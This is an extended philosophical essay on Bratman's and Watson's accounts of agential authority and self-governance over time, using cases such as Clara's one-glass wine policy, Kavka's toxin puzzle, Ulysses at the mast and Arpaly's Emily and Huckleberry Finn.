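According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Rational and Social Agency*, a 2014 collection on Bratman's work, Wallace's essay "Reasons, Policies, and the Real Self" holds that identifying with a desire necessarily involves believing that one has good reason to act on it. If Wallace is right, the third step is false as it stands, because a policy could organise someone's life for decades without speaking for her if she saw no good reason to follow it.

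According to the reviewer, Bratman holds that a judgment about reasons can play the role of identification but isn't necessary for it. He has in mind choices that a person's reasons leave open, like the one Sartre's young man faces. Wallace doubts that there are many such choices. He thinks that even when two ways of life are equally valuable or impossible to compare, a person's interests, talents and emotional vulnerabilities usually give her conclusive reason to choose one.

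The reviewer answers that this treats incomparable options as if they were tied. Suppose a woman can't compare the value of a life in public service with that of a life centred on her family. Learning that she is better at public service and enjoys it more doesn't make it clear that she should be an absentee parent. This seems right about the largest choices. Wallace is more convincing about smaller ones, such as which of two equally good hobbies to take up, where temperament often decides.

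Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith press a similar objection in the same volume. They imagine an agent who meets all of Bratman's conditions for identifying with a desire but believes that the desire would not survive rational scrutiny. They conclude that she doesn't really value its object and would not be autonomous in pursuing it. The reviewer replies that Sayre-McCord and Smith overlook people who have no belief about how their commitments compare in value with the alternatives. So the example shows at most that a negative judgment rules out identification, not that identification requires a positive one.

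This is still a substantial concession. If a negative judgment can take away a policy's authority, then organising a person's life does not always give a policy authority. The concession deals with Dana's third variant, since her policy stops speaking for her once she judges the thesis pointless. But the four steps do not explain why her judgment should have this effect.

Kevin raises the same question. If a judgment can constitute identification, Bratman can say that Kevin governs himself through his judgment about the summer, and the counterexample fails. But Kevin's judgment is a few minutes old and has not yet organised anything, so its authority can hardly come from Lockean ties it has created. Bratman can accommodate Kevin only by admitting another source of authority, which Watson would say was the primary one from the start.

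### An addict who plans

Franklin's addict has only a craving, but Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* describes an unwilling addict who has a plan. He still holds his resolution to give up drugs, but he also intends to buy some from his dealer, and he works out how to get the money and when to go. On the doorstep he is frightened of the dealer and wants to run away.

Hinchman points out that the addict would still be weak-willed if he ran away out of fear. He would not be acting on his resolution, and he would be failing to do what he intended, which was to buy drugs. Hinchman calls this "akrasia within akrasia", *akrasia* being the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment. It would be irrational for the addict to drop his intention merely out of fear, so the intention has the stability that intentions are supposed to have, yet the purchase isn't fully attributable to him.

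The case is meant to refute Bratman's explanation of why it is rational to stick to an intention. On Hinchman's reading, Bratman explains this by the intention's authority to speak for the agent, but the addict's intention is stable without that authority. Hinchman argues that it is enough for the addict to claim the purchase as his own while he plans it. The case is also a problem for the third step, because the addict's plan refers back and forth across time and coordinates his whole day.

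Bratman can reply to this second threat that he gives authority to policies about what to count as a reason, not to every plan. The plan to buy drugs concerns a single visit and conflicts with a general resolution. This reply works for the addict as Hinchman describes him, but less well if he buys from the same dealer every Friday and has settled into treating relief from withdrawal as a good enough reason. He then has one policy in favor of buying drugs and another against it. Since the two conflict, Bratman's conditions imply that neither speaks for him, although most people would say that his resolution does. The natural explanation for their view is that he thinks he ought to stop.

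Hinchman has a more general doubt about the first step. He agrees that whoever performs an action must remain the same person while performing it. The action must also form a single exercise of self-government, but Hinchman thinks this is a different requirement, and that a theory of it need not draw on a theory of personal identity. Ruth would be the same person at the end of the promotion meeting whether she kept to her policy or gave in to her desire for revenge. If her policy speaks for her, that is probably because of how it organises her thinking, not because she would otherwise be someone else.

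### Incoherent intentions and mixed feelings

The fourth step requires a person's standpoint to be coherent enough to give a clear answer. Bratman also uses this requirement to explain why people have reason to keep their intentions coherent. Someone who has reason to govern her own life has reason to avoid incoherence if it would leave her without a standpoint.

Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, argues that a person with incoherent intentions can still have a definite stance. His young son intends to go for a bike ride and believes that he will go only if he does his chores, which he won't do unless he intends to. But he doesn't intend to do them. On Bratman's view, there is no fact about where the boy stands on the ride. That is hard to believe if he is thoroughly keen on riding and has merely failed to face up to the chores. He is being irrational, but if asked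 what he wanted to do that afternoon, he would give a clear and truthful answer.

Brunero also argues that Bratman's approach counts against ambivalence even when it is sensible, as it often is. Frankfurt described ambivalence as a "disease of the will" that leaves a person without a place to stand. If Frankfurt is right, Bratman's reasoning gives people a weighty reason not to be ambivalent. Brunero imagines Sally, who would find an academic career in philosophy fulfilling but could give much more to charity if she took a duller job in Silicon Valley. She identifies with both aims. She could choose philosophy and succeed at it while still having mixed feelings, without being irrational.

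Bratman has a good answer about Sally because he requires coherence among policies, not feelings. Once she has chosen philosophy and settled how much weight to give charity, her policies can be consistent even if she still regrets the money she can't donate. This answer requires him to disagree with Frankfurt, who thought a divided will was always bad in some respect.

The boy on his bike is harder to explain away. Bratman asks only for sufficient coherence, so he could say that the boy's intentions are coherent enough to settle that he is in favour of the ride, though not how he will get to go. This reply would save the fourth step, but it would also concede Brunero's point that some incoherent people do have a place where they stand. The wish to have one therefore can't give everyone a reason to be coherent. This damages Bratman's defence of the norms of planning, but not his account of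 authority.

### Leaving one's policies behind

The critics discussed so far accept that a self-governing person is unified, though most of them disagree with Bratman about how. Millgram thinks that good agency need not be unified in this way. He argues that human beings specialise closely in one environment after another, and that a policy works only while its environment is stable. Sometimes even a person's most basic policies about what matters turn out to be wrong, and she may need to abandon them all at once.

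Millgram's central example is a Jewish academic in 1930s Germany who has organised his whole life around scholarship but decides to give up his career and leave the country. Leaving may be the most self-governed thing he ever does, yet his policies don't guide it. As Brent explains in a 2018 review of *Rational and Social Agency*, Millgram thinks they can't, because they were made for the world he is leaving. The man has to respond to other signals, such as frustration and boredom, which can be rational guides to when to move on.

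Bratman replies that a change this radical is self-governed only if some stable, high-level intention guides it, because otherwise the academic has merely been lucky. He is right that frustration alone isn't self-government, since frustrated people leave good situations as well as bad ones. But the intention he requires is likely to be very general, such as an intention to keep one's family safe. Many of the academic's colleagues presumably had the same intention and stayed. The academic differed from them in seeing that his other policies no longer made sense. The Notre Dame reviewer proposes that this kind of judgment, rather than a plan, makes the break his own.

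Millgram then rejects the first step, describing a human being as the "substrate" of a series of agents, each suited to a different stretch of life. This seems to go further than the example warrants. The academic will remember his students and miss his library, so he keeps many Lockean ties even if he keeps none of his policies. The example is a stronger objection to the third step, since it shows that the attitudes that have done most to organise a person's life may be the ones that person has most reason to throw out. It doesn't show that the academic could manage without policies for long, since he will need new ones once he has found work in another country.

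Brent draws a different lesson from the same case. He takes Bratman to assume that a person is a collection of connected mental states, and suggests that she could instead be a living thing that has those states. Franklin reports that Bratman denies trying to reduce persons in this way. If Brent's alternative is correct, the first step is false. Bratman could still say that policies organise a person's activity in a way that nothing else in her does, but not that they have authority because they help to make her who she is.

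Most people may also care less about this kind of organisation than Bratman supposes. In a review of Bratman's later essays, Millgram observes that readers of romances and thrillers enjoy imagining being swept away, and that people readily have children or take jobs that make planning difficult. He infers that most people rank self-government well below convenience. This inference is a little hasty, because having a child is one of the longest plans anyone undertakes.

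### Policies one keeps and values one cannot leave

Watson argued that values have authority because a person can't step outside all of them at once. Bratman does not say this about policies. Millgram notes that David Velleman looked for a mental state that a person can't disavow, whereas Bratman looks for one that she doesn't disavow. On Bratman's view, Ruth could drop her policy about revenge tomorrow. The policy speaks for her because it is in force and she has no policy against it.

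Watson's argument accounts better for upheaval. The émigré can give up nearly all his policies because he judges that they no longer fit. He can't give up all his judgments about what is worth doing in the same way, since he would have none left to criticise them by. Someone who asks whether to keep a policy is normally asking whether there is good reason to keep it, and her answer depends on her values.

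The argument helps less with Sartre's young man, who does not want to disown either his mother or the Free French. Bratman can say that the cause the young man has since organised his life around now represents him.

The same distinction applies to Dana's case. In the fourth variant, she thinks music and the thesis are equally worthwhile, so her values don't settle what to do on Wednesday, and her policy is the best evidence of where she stands. In the third variant, she has followed the policy for eight months of evenings but has come to think the thesis is not worth finishing, and it is difficult to see how those evenings could outweigh that judgment.

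## Temptation that changes a person's judgment

Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug while still thinking that he should refrain. Someone who gives in to an ordinary temptation often has no such conflict, because she briefly thinks that giving in is best. According to the review of Richard Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Holton considers this typical of everyday temptation but thinks that addicts often act against a judgment they still hold.

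A judgment shift is a temporary change in a person's judgment caused by temptation. Dana has one in the second variant of her case, when she judges on Wednesday that the concert is the better choice. Watson and Bratman disagree most sharply about such cases, because the person now judges one action to be better while her policy is to do another.

### The one-glass policy

Bratman discussed an example in 2005. Suppose Clara enjoys a pleasant dinner and also likes to get some work done afterwards. A glass of wine improves the dinner, and two glasses would improve it more, but the second leaves her unfit for work. In the morning she ranks one glass above two, so she adopts a policy of having only one glass at dinner. When someone offers her a second glass that evening, she ranks two above one, just this once. She still thinks a habit of one glass is better than a habit of two, and she knows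 that she will regret the second glass if she drinks it.

For example, suppose that the second glass is worth 6 to Clara and the evening's work is worth 10, and that she halves the value of anything that is not immediate.

| When Clara compares them | Second glass | Evening's work | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 3 | 5 | Work |
| At dinner | 6 | 5 | Wine |
| The next morning | 3 | 5 | Work |

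The wine and the work stay the same, but their ranking reverses at dinner because only the wine is immediate then. It reverses again when both are in the past.

Not every way of discounting the future has this effect. If Clara halved a value for each stage of delay, then in the morning the wine would be worth 3 and the work, which comes one stage later, would be worth 2.5. She would prefer the wine to the work at both breakfast and dinner, and would see no point in the policy.

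Discounting is only one model of the shift. Holton suggests that people who expect to give in don't like to think of themselves as acting badly, so they come to believe that giving in is best. Rioux, in *A Higher-Order Approach to Diachronic Continence*, points out that a person whose judgment shifts under temptation may be responding properly to something new. For example, Clara's host may have opened a much better bottle than she expected.

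Decision theorists usually treat temptation as a temporary shift in preferences. Thoma (2018), in *Temptation and preference-based instrumental rationality*, explains why this creates a puzzle. Clara seems to do better by her own standards if she refuses the second glass without paying for any device to stop her, but to refuse it she has to act against the preferences she has at the time. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* adds that the standard framework suggests people will always give in, so theorists need to explain how anyone resists.

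### Watson's view at the dinner table

On Watson's account, a person acts freely when she does what she judges best, all things considered. At dinner Clara judges it best to have the second glass, so she acts freely if she drinks it. If she refuses because of her policy, she acts against her own judgment, and her refusal looks like weakness of will.

Watson's cool-moment test, which relies on what a person would defend when calm and not deceiving herself, may not restore the morning's verdict, because Clara may be calm at dinner. She knows how the rest of the evening will go and that she will regret the wine, and she isn't deceiving herself. If we ask her which principles and ends define a good life, she will say at dinner what she said at breakfast, that she should generally stop at one glass. That principle doesn't require her to stop at one tonight. By her present ranking, the best series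 of dinners has two glasses tonight and one on every later evening, and at dinner tomorrow she will again prefer two glasses that night and one on every evening after it.

A better defence of Watson depends on how Clara regards the discount. When neither the wine nor the work is immediate, she ranks the work higher, in line with their full values of 6 and 10. If she regards the halving as a distortion that she would correct if she could, her ranking at dinner misrepresents what she values, and Watson can say that the work matters more to her. If she sincerely thinks that pleasures are worth more when they are at hand, he has to say that the wine matters more.

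That seems a reasonable way to distinguish someone who is carried away from someone who lives for the moment. But it gives no role to Clara's decision to adopt her policy. She adopted it because she foresaw evenings like this one, yet Watson's verdict would be the same if she had never adopted it.

### Two arguments for keeping the policy

Bratman asked whether Clara could rationally refuse even if she has stopped to think and still ranks the second glass higher. He meant instrumental rationality, which is relative to a person's present ends, values, policies and commitments, whether or not these are good. Clara should refuse according to her policy but drink according to her ranking. Bales and Handfield (2021) regard this clash as a fundamental threat to the normative force of resolutions, since temptation so often comes with a shift in judgment. Bratman questioned the common assumption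 among philosophers that a person's ranking at the time of action determines what it is rational for her to do.

Bratman's first argument appeals to agential authority, which he thinks belongs mainly to attitudes that organise a person's thought and action over time. Clara's one-glass policy organises many evenings, whereas her preference for two glasses tonight is only an intention to give the wine more weight in her reasoning at this dinner. The policy therefore has the stronger claim to represent where she stands.

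The argument depends heavily on the contrast between the general and the particular. Suppose Clara's sister announces her engagement at dinner and proposes a toast. Clara's judgment that this evening deserves an exception is as limited in scope as her judgment about an ordinary second glass, but most people would think it represents her well. The argument also applies poorly to resolutions about a single occasion. If Clara resolves in the morning to have only one drink at tonight's party, her resolution and her later judgment both concern one evening. Bratman now thinks his early efforts to show that a resolution can outrank a present evaluation cover too few cases of willpower.

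Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, raises a related doubt about Bratman's emphasis on policies. He uses "diachronic will" to mean the capacity to settle one's future conduct in advance. He argues that particular intentions and plans contribute as much to a unified life as general policies do. If so, Clara's policy cannot get its authority from being general.

Bratman's second argument concerns the stability of intentions. He grants that a person's present ranking normally determines what it is rational for her to do. He also denies that Clara's policy gives her an extra reason to refuse. She adopted it because of her earlier ranking, so counting both would count the same considerations twice. Treating the policy as an extra reason would also let people give themselves reasons to do almost anything merely by deciding to do it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

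Instead, he argues that the practical benefits of stable intentions support a presumption in favour of following through, even after reconsideration, as long as the person does not distrust how she formed the intention. The presumption places the burden of proof on the case for drinking, but it is not an additional reason against drinking.

Normally Clara's present ranking would meet that burden. Keeping a policy when she now ranks a specific alternative higher would usually be what Bratman calls "policy worship". He modelled the phrase on J. J. C. Smart's complaint about "rule worship", which is following a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

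Bratman therefore appeals to anticipated regret to explain why Clara's ranking does not defeat the presumption in favour of her policy. Clara knows she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses. A planner normally identifies with how she will see things later, so this knowledge can deprive her present ranking of its usual force, leaving the presumption in place. When she doesn't expect to regret an exception, as with her sister's toast, her present ranking defeats the presumption.

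This argument is much better than the first because it distinguishes the toast from the ordinary second glass. But not every feeling of regret can have authority. Someone with a strict upbringing may know that she will feel guilty tomorrow if she dances at a wedding tonight, but also that she will have done nothing wrong. That guilt gives her no reason to sit down. Bratman can say that she does not identify with her future guilt, but then we need to know what identifying with it involves. The natural answer is that it involves thinking the guilt would be justified. If Clara judges at dinner that drinking is best, she may think that her regret will be unjustified too.

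Hinchman, in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), keeps the later point of view but changes what the person assesses from it. He describes a third perspective, from which she looks back at how the self that forms the intention is related to the self that acts on it. This perspective belongs to neither self. From there, he thinks, the important question is whether she was right to trust herself. Clara could then ask at dinner whether her morning judgment deserves her trust, which is easier to answer than whether she will feel bad tomorrow.

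In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun (2023) argues for a view that Bratman tries to avoid. On this view, making a resolution gives a person an additional reason to keep it, much as making a promise does, and it can be rational to act on this reason even after a judgment shift. An obvious difficulty with the comparison is that someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Clara is both parties to her resolution, so she could apparently release herself at dinner.

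### Self-governance over time as an end

By 2017 Bratman had turned from the rationality of willpower to its place in self-governance. If Clara keeps her resolution at the party although she now thinks it would be better to drink, she acts against her present evaluation, which usually counts as a failure of self-governance. If she drinks, she breaks the connection between her morning plan and what she does that evening, and so does not govern herself over time. Neither choice seems to count as self-governance over time, yet willpower is one of the first examples of it that people would give.

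Bratman considers several solutions. Clara could make a side bet that she will stop at one drink, but people often resist temptation without any such arrangement. She could bring her present evaluation into line with her earlier and later ones, as if averaging three readings from an unreliable instrument. But at the party she thinks the other two are wrong, and it isn't clear why she should care about agreement for its own sake. This adjustment would also give her resolution no role.

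She might instead have another concern that favours keeping the resolution. Jordan Howard Sobel suggested that an agent may especially value steadfastness. Bratman objects that caring about steadfastness for its own sake amounts to a liking for mental tidiness. Thomas Kelly argued that it can be sensible to want to redeem one's past efforts, so that they were not in vain. This would help someone who had already made sacrifices for her resolution, but Clara may have done nothing yet except make hers.

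Bratman himself proposes that one of her ends is self-governance over time. An end here is something a person cares about for its own sake, and unlike her intentions, her ends need not all be achievable together. This end, together with her resolution, can shift her practical standpoint back towards refusing. Her standpoint shapes what matters to her, and so how she evaluates her options, so her evaluation can then change back as well. If it does, she refuses the drink as she now judges best, and governs herself both at that moment and over time.

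In the earlier figures, drinking scores 6 at the party and refusing scores 5. If the value Clara places on governing herself over time adds 2 to refusing, it scores 7 and she should refuse. If it adds only 0.5, drinking still scores higher. In that case Clara can govern herself at the party by drinking, although she does not govern herself over time. Bratman accepts that people sometimes abandon a plan decisively in this way, and in *Rational Planning Agency* he calls the resulting position a "modest plan conservatism".

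This end supports refusing only if Clara would govern herself by refusing, but whether she would may depend on that support. Bratman deals with this circularity by asking what her standpoint would favour if the support were included. With the end's 2 points included, it would favour refusing, so the condition holds. The account is therefore consistent, but it will not persuade someone at a party who doesn't already care about self-governance over time.

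The later model also brings Bratman closer to Watson than his 2005 arguments did. In this model, Clara governs herself at the party because her judgment once again agrees with her resolution, not because she acts against her settled judgment. Watson could accept this by treating self-governance over time as one more thing that she values. He would still have to agree that the resolution changed what she had reason to do, since without it she would have no plan to carry through.

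### The toxin puzzle

If this end can support refusing a drink, it might also support keeping plans that nobody should keep. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an eccentric billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives tomorrow morning, and you don't have to drink the toxin to get it. Forming the intention is difficult because you know that by the afternoon you will have the money and no apparent reason to make yourself ill.

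Bratman supposes that someone does form the intention and gets the money. If he then drinks the toxin, he carries out his plan, just as Clara carries out hers by refusing the wine. Having self-governance over time as an end would seem to favour both acts. Bratman doesn't think it is enough to reply that avoiding a day's illness matters more than carrying out the plan. If the end can outweigh a desire for wine, he sees no principled way to guarantee that it never outweighs a desire to stay well.

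Bratman finds the difference in how each person would look back on the choice. Clara would be glad that she refused, whereas the man would regret having drunk the toxin. Bratman thinks both plans extend beyond the act to a time of later reflection, which he calls "plan's end". By refusing, Clara acts in harmony with both her earlier and later selves, while the man who drinks the toxin acts in harmony only with his earlier self.

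This gives the right answer about the toxin, but much depends on when a plan ends. Clara may regret the wine the next morning but remember the dinner fondly ten years later. Bratman uses the plan to determine the relevant period, which is easy enough for a plan about one evening but much harder for a plan to become a musician or raise a child.

Ferrero discusses David Gauthier's alternative test, which is to assess the whole course of action, including the part already completed. A million dollars for a day's illness is an excellent bargain, so this test seems to favour drinking the toxin. Bratman objects that a person acts at a particular time and can no longer affect the past. Ferrero replies that the person can accept this and still care how her next step fits with what she has already done. A pianist who has played three movements of a sonata has a reason to play the fourth that she would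 not otherwise have had. Ferrero allows that Bratman's forward-looking test may suit the toxin case, where the earlier steps matter only for the money they brought in.

### Ulysses at the mast

Bratman denies that Ulysses governs himself over time, even though Ulysses would certainly have regretted steering towards the Sirens. Self-governance over time requires a person to govern herself at each relevant moment, and the ropes prevent Ulysses from doing so while the Sirens sing. He gets safely past them by managing himself as he might manage another person.

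Clara would be managing herself in the same way if she asked a friend to lock up the wine after the first glass. A side bet is less drastic, since it leaves her free to drink but gives her a new reason not to. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, would still distinguish it from simply keeping a resolution. They describe someone who decides to have fruit for dessert and gives away all her ice cream, so that getting more would mean a trip across town. When she eats the fruit that evening, she acts on a fresh decision, made because ice cream has become too much trouble. Someone who decides in the afternoon to have strawberries, and then just gets them out of the fridge after dinner, acts on her original decision.

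Self-management is often sensible, and Ulysses was right to have himself tied to the mast rather than drown. But if Clara needs her friend to lock the cupboard every evening, her policy guides her friend's conduct more than her own.

### Resolutions that stay closed

Holton thinks that resolutions usually work without any contest between past and present judgments. On his account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. If Clara's resolution works, she declines the second glass without reconsidering, so her judgment does not shift. If she had reconsidered, she would have judged that drinking was best.

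Not reconsidering is attractive because it does not require Clara to act against what she thinks. As Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out, Holton recommends it because she would abandon her resolution if she reconsidered, and he agrees that keeping the resolution would then be irrational. Watson could accept all of this, since Clara's most recent judgment about the second glass is the one she made in the morning, and she follows it.

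Sarah Paul objected in a review of Holton's book that people often do reconsider. Bratman agrees with her and developed his later model partly for such cases. A person holding out her glass and wondering whether to have it filled has already reopened the question, and Holton's account is of little further help to her.

Other critics doubt that the second intention could protect the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that the second intention is just as susceptible to temptation as the first would be on its own. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so salient that any separate reasons for the second intention will not be enough. This resembles Watson's complaint about Frankfurt's hierarchy, that another attitude of the same kind brings no special protection. The objection is less damaging if the resolution has become a habit. Clara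 may put her hand over her glass at dinner out of habit, without exercising any intention to resist.

Paul herself thinks a decision must carry some weight beyond the reasons for making it. Suppose someone decides on one of two equally good restaurants and then goes to the other. She loses nothing directly, but she gets evidence that her decisions do not determine what she does. This makes it harder to rely on them when she needs to, for example in resisting temptation. In Clara's case, a second glass would also do some damage to tomorrow's policy, but she would halve that damage, as she halves everything that is not immediate. Drinking scores 6 at dinner and refusing scores 5, so the damage would have to be more than 2 before halving to change her mind.

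### Whether past decisions threaten autonomy

Nefsky and Tenenbaum think much of this debate tries to solve a problem that does not exist. The supposed problem is how a person can act autonomously on a past decision when her earlier self seems to be directing her. Their example is someone who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch, hears the church bells at noon, and goes to get one. David Velleman and Paul argue that her decision must have given her a new reason to go, since otherwise it would control her without engaging her own judgment.

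Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that this gets her motive wrong. She chose the burrito because it would be delicious, but on these theories she now eats it partly to protect her autonomy or her ability to make effective decisions. The same objection applies to Bratman's later model. Clara resolved to have one drink for the sake of her work, but on his model her end of self-governance decides her choice at the party.

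They add that giving someone a new reason can be a way of manipulating her. Suppose you refuse to do my laundry because you are cleaning your house. I scatter the laundry over your floor and block the doors, knowing that you won't consider the house clean while any laundry is there. You now have to wash my clothes or give up cleaning. I have plainly interfered with your autonomy, even though I worked entirely through your rational capacities. So a past decision can still be harmful even if it influences the person through her reasons.

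Their own solution is that the same person decides to eat the burrito and later eats it. She formed the intention freely and acted because of it, and the few hours in between make no difference. The problem seems real only if we think of her earlier self as somebody else, but somebody else could not have formed her intention for her.

This is convincing for the lunch example. Clara's case is harder because her judgment has changed. Nefsky and Tenenbaum say that someone who changes her evaluation and acts on the old one is not autonomous, and is at best weak-willed. This agrees with Watson's original view. But they also describe cases in which a person has good reason not to deliberate. In one, a woman has promised to finish a quilt for her aunt and expects her cousin to invite her to karaoke. When the evening comes, she keeps repeating "quilt for auntie!" to stop herself from reconsidering.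 In another, a woman jumps into a cold, deep pool after her wedding ring and repeats "must get the ring" to avoid thinking about the cold. She protects her better judgment in the same way, although she made no plan in advance.

The comparison shows that an earlier judgment does not deserve trust simply because it is earlier. The swimmer and the quilter both have reason to think that deliberating now would lead them to the wrong decision, and Clara has similar evidence if she has regretted the second glass on many past evenings. Rioux explores this possibility using debates about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one is thinking. Such evidence might justify Clara in keeping her policy even when she can find no flaw in the case for drinking.

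Ferrero has a similar idea about decisions. He thinks people divide the work of deliberation between different times. A past decision gives a person reason not to reopen the question if her conditions for deliberating have not improved since, and if she could expect to reach the same conclusion again in equally good conditions. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this makes acting on one's own decision too much like taking an expert's advice, and that it doesn't fit decisions about lunch, since people often know better at noon than they did earlier what they would like to eat. But the comparison with advice seems apt for Clara, whose conditions for deliberating are worse at dinner. Ferrero's view, like Watson's cool-moment test, requires some way of telling good conditions from bad ones, and Clara's record of regret provides at least a rough guide.

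### What a will that reaches across time is good for

Ferrero argues that a diachronic will makes possible activities that people could not otherwise engage in, and he does not think that resisting temptation is the main purpose of settling one's conduct in advance. In such an activity, each step depends on the shape of the whole. A bacterium that always moves towards the higher concentration of glucose responds only to its immediate surroundings, and it has made progress even if it stops halfway to the source. But a builder who stops before placing the keystone of an arch may be left with a heap of stones. Conversations, friendships and pieces of music also have this structure, since what someone should do next depends on what has happened so far and where it is leading.

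Such an activity also requires the person to keep seeing it as worthwhile. If she has to trick or bribe herself into each step, the result may look the same from outside, but she is no longer pursuing a single activity throughout. *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* (Ferrero 2022) argues that the passage of time by itself threatens to alienate people from their earlier and later selves. These selves must share a practical standpoint, whereas Nefsky and Tenenbaum's solution might suggest that remaining the same person is enough.

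At dinner, Clara still mostly agrees with her morning self. She prefers a life of single glasses and productive evenings, but she now wants the second glass tonight. How much she loses by drinking it depends on her work that evening. If she is answering letters, she loses one evening's letters. If a colleague needs her part of a joint paper by midnight, the second glass could waste weeks of effort by both of them, and she would have a strong reason to refuse it even if she had never made a policy about wine.

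## Acting well against one's own values or policies

People sometimes do well to give in to an impulse, and the impulse can seem more their own than the judgment or rule they are going against. Watson and Bratman both built their theories around a different kind of conflict. When Clara wants a second glass of wine, her wish for it seems foreign to her, and the only dispute is whether that is because it conflicts with her values or with her policy.

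### Embracing what one does not judge best

In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), Watson raised a difficulty of this sort for his own theory. He described a person who wholeheartedly does something that she does not think best. She finds it fun or thrilling and does it without compunction, although she thinks it a pity that it isn't also the best thing she could do. Suppose a surgeon with young children thinks that, all things considered, she ought to sell her motorcycle, but one Sunday she rides it on mountain roads and enjoys herself enormously. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she acts against her judgment, but she doesn't complain that an alien force is driving her. Franklin considers this the most pressing problem for Watson's original theory.

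Whereas the music lover judged death metal good without valuing it, the surgeon stands fully behind her ride without judging it best. Watson considered defining valuing as caring about something because one thinks it valuable. That definition excludes the music lover, who doesn't care about death metal, but it doesn't help with the surgeon. She sees plenty of value in riding and cares about it, but she can't reconcile this ride with the general principles she would defend.

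People often do enthusiastically what they think second best, so a defender of Watson's 1975 view can't conclude from the surgeon's gladness that she must really think riding best. Gorman has a starker example, in which a woman commits a crime to help an unworthy former lover because she still has some love for him. She may think that nothing justifies the crime, but it is plainly her own act.

Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that some agents pose problems for every theory that explains autonomy by endorsement, whether that means a second-order desire, a judgment about reasons or a lack of alienation. She proposes separating two forms of endorsement that both contribute to autonomy. The surgeon's case suggests one such distinction, since she accepts her motive but doesn't think her choice is justified. If accepting a motive is enough to make an act one's own, Watson has to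 give up the claim that free action always follows the agent's judgment of what is best. He could still say that the unwilling addict is unfree, but he would have to explain this by the addict's estrangement from his craving, which was Frankfurt's subject.

### Emily's doctorate

The surgeon embraces her act, though she may be foolish to ride. In "On Acting Rationally against One's Best Judgment" (2000), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly described someone who disowns her act but seems right to do it. As *acting rationally* (2019) recounts the case, Emily is studying for a PhD in chemistry and judges that she should finish it. She is dissatisfied and unmotivated because her talents lie elsewhere and the programme doesn't fit her research interests, but she never considers these facts when she asks herself whether to continue. One day she quits on impulse, and she may well call herself irrational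 for doing so. A few years later, settled in a new job, she understands what was wrong and gives those same facts as her reasons for leaving.

Elizabeth Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue*, agrees that Emily was more rational in leaving than she would have been in staying. Emily's instincts reflected things she had noticed that were missing from her judgment. But she would have done better still to recognise that chemistry didn't suit her, change her mind and then leave.

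One might object that Emily was lucky, since she could hardly have left for good reasons if she could not have said why she was leaving. Arpaly replied that people often act for reasons without deliberating. A tennis player has no time to think before some of her shots, but we still call them brilliant. Arpaly also described another version of Emily, who never deliberates about leaving but takes in the evidence over three years until she realizes that she should go. *acting rationally* raises the possibility that such cases merely involve a different kind of deliberation. If they do, the Emily who quits on an impulse may have been deliberating in that way too. Whether she was lucky depends on what caused her unhappiness. If a bad winter had caused it, and chemistry merely happened not to suit her, she would have been lucky.

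Whether Emily was rational to leave is a different question from whether leaving was good for her. Leaving would have been just as rational if her new employer had gone bankrupt within a month, though worse for her, and it would have been irrational if she had left because of a horoscope, even if it turned out well for her. We also can't tell from either answer whether leaving was her own act, in the sense that Frankfurt and Watson were trying to explain.

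Emily's case counts most strongly against the common assumption that acting against one's best judgment is always irrational. A follower of Watson would naturally make this assumption, because Watson associated a person's values with her reason, but his theory of free action doesn't require it.

Watson also has a good reply to the question of whether leaving was Emily's own act, because her judgment depended on her factual beliefs as well as her values. Suppose Emily gives absorbing work a value of 10 and dull work 0. She thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of absorbing work if she stays and a 50 per cent chance if she leaves, so staying scores 7 and leaving 5. If her three years in the laboratory support a chance of only 30 per cent, staying should have scored 3, which is less than leaving. Her values are the same in both calculations, but she overestimated her chance of absorbing work if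 she stayed. Her unhappiness reflected a better estimate, so she left against her judgment but in accordance with her values.

This reply fits the suggestion in Mitchell-Yellin's *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014) that a person's evaluative commitments are ends she ranks by their worth. Emily can still rank her ends the same way and draw the wrong conclusion about whether to stay.

It does require a change to the theory, however. On Watson's original account, if Emily left because she could not have stood another day in the laboratory, she left unfreely, because she was unable to do what she judged best. If she had first realized that she should leave, she would have left freely. Yet in both cases she spent the same three years noticing the same facts, and the only difference is whether she had concluded from them that she should leave. It is hard to believe that this makes only one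 of the departures her own act. Watson would do better to let a person's standpoint include her ends as well as her conclusions about what to do.

None of this means that people should defy their best judgment, and Arpaly explicitly declines to advise it. Harman explains why such advice would be hard to follow. Suppose the reasons I can state favour one job, but I have a strong gut feeling in favour of another. If I decide to trust the feeling, I have changed my judgment and am no longer acting against it. Harman concludes only that a person who feels inclined to act against her considered judgment shouldn't automatically assume that doing so would be irrational.

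Harman expects Arpaly would also warn that gut feelings are unreliable. Someone who knows she is unhealthily power-hungry should be suspicious of her inclination to become head of department. But a person with too little self-esteem may mistake a reasonable ambition for hunger for power. Dana has a history of evenings she regretted, so she has some reason to distrust her sudden enthusiasm for the concert. Emily's unhappiness had lasted for years, which made it better evidence that something was wrong.

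### Huckleberry Finn and the whole self

Watson's reply about Emily worked because she had made a factual mistake. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, is mistaken about right and wrong. He believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets out to turn Jim in, but he finds himself lying to protect him.

Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call acting rightly against one's own moral convictions "inverse akrasia". According to Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, they think Huck deserves praise because he acts out of a recognition that Jim is a human being like himself, and so shows that he is "a good boy with his heart in the right place".

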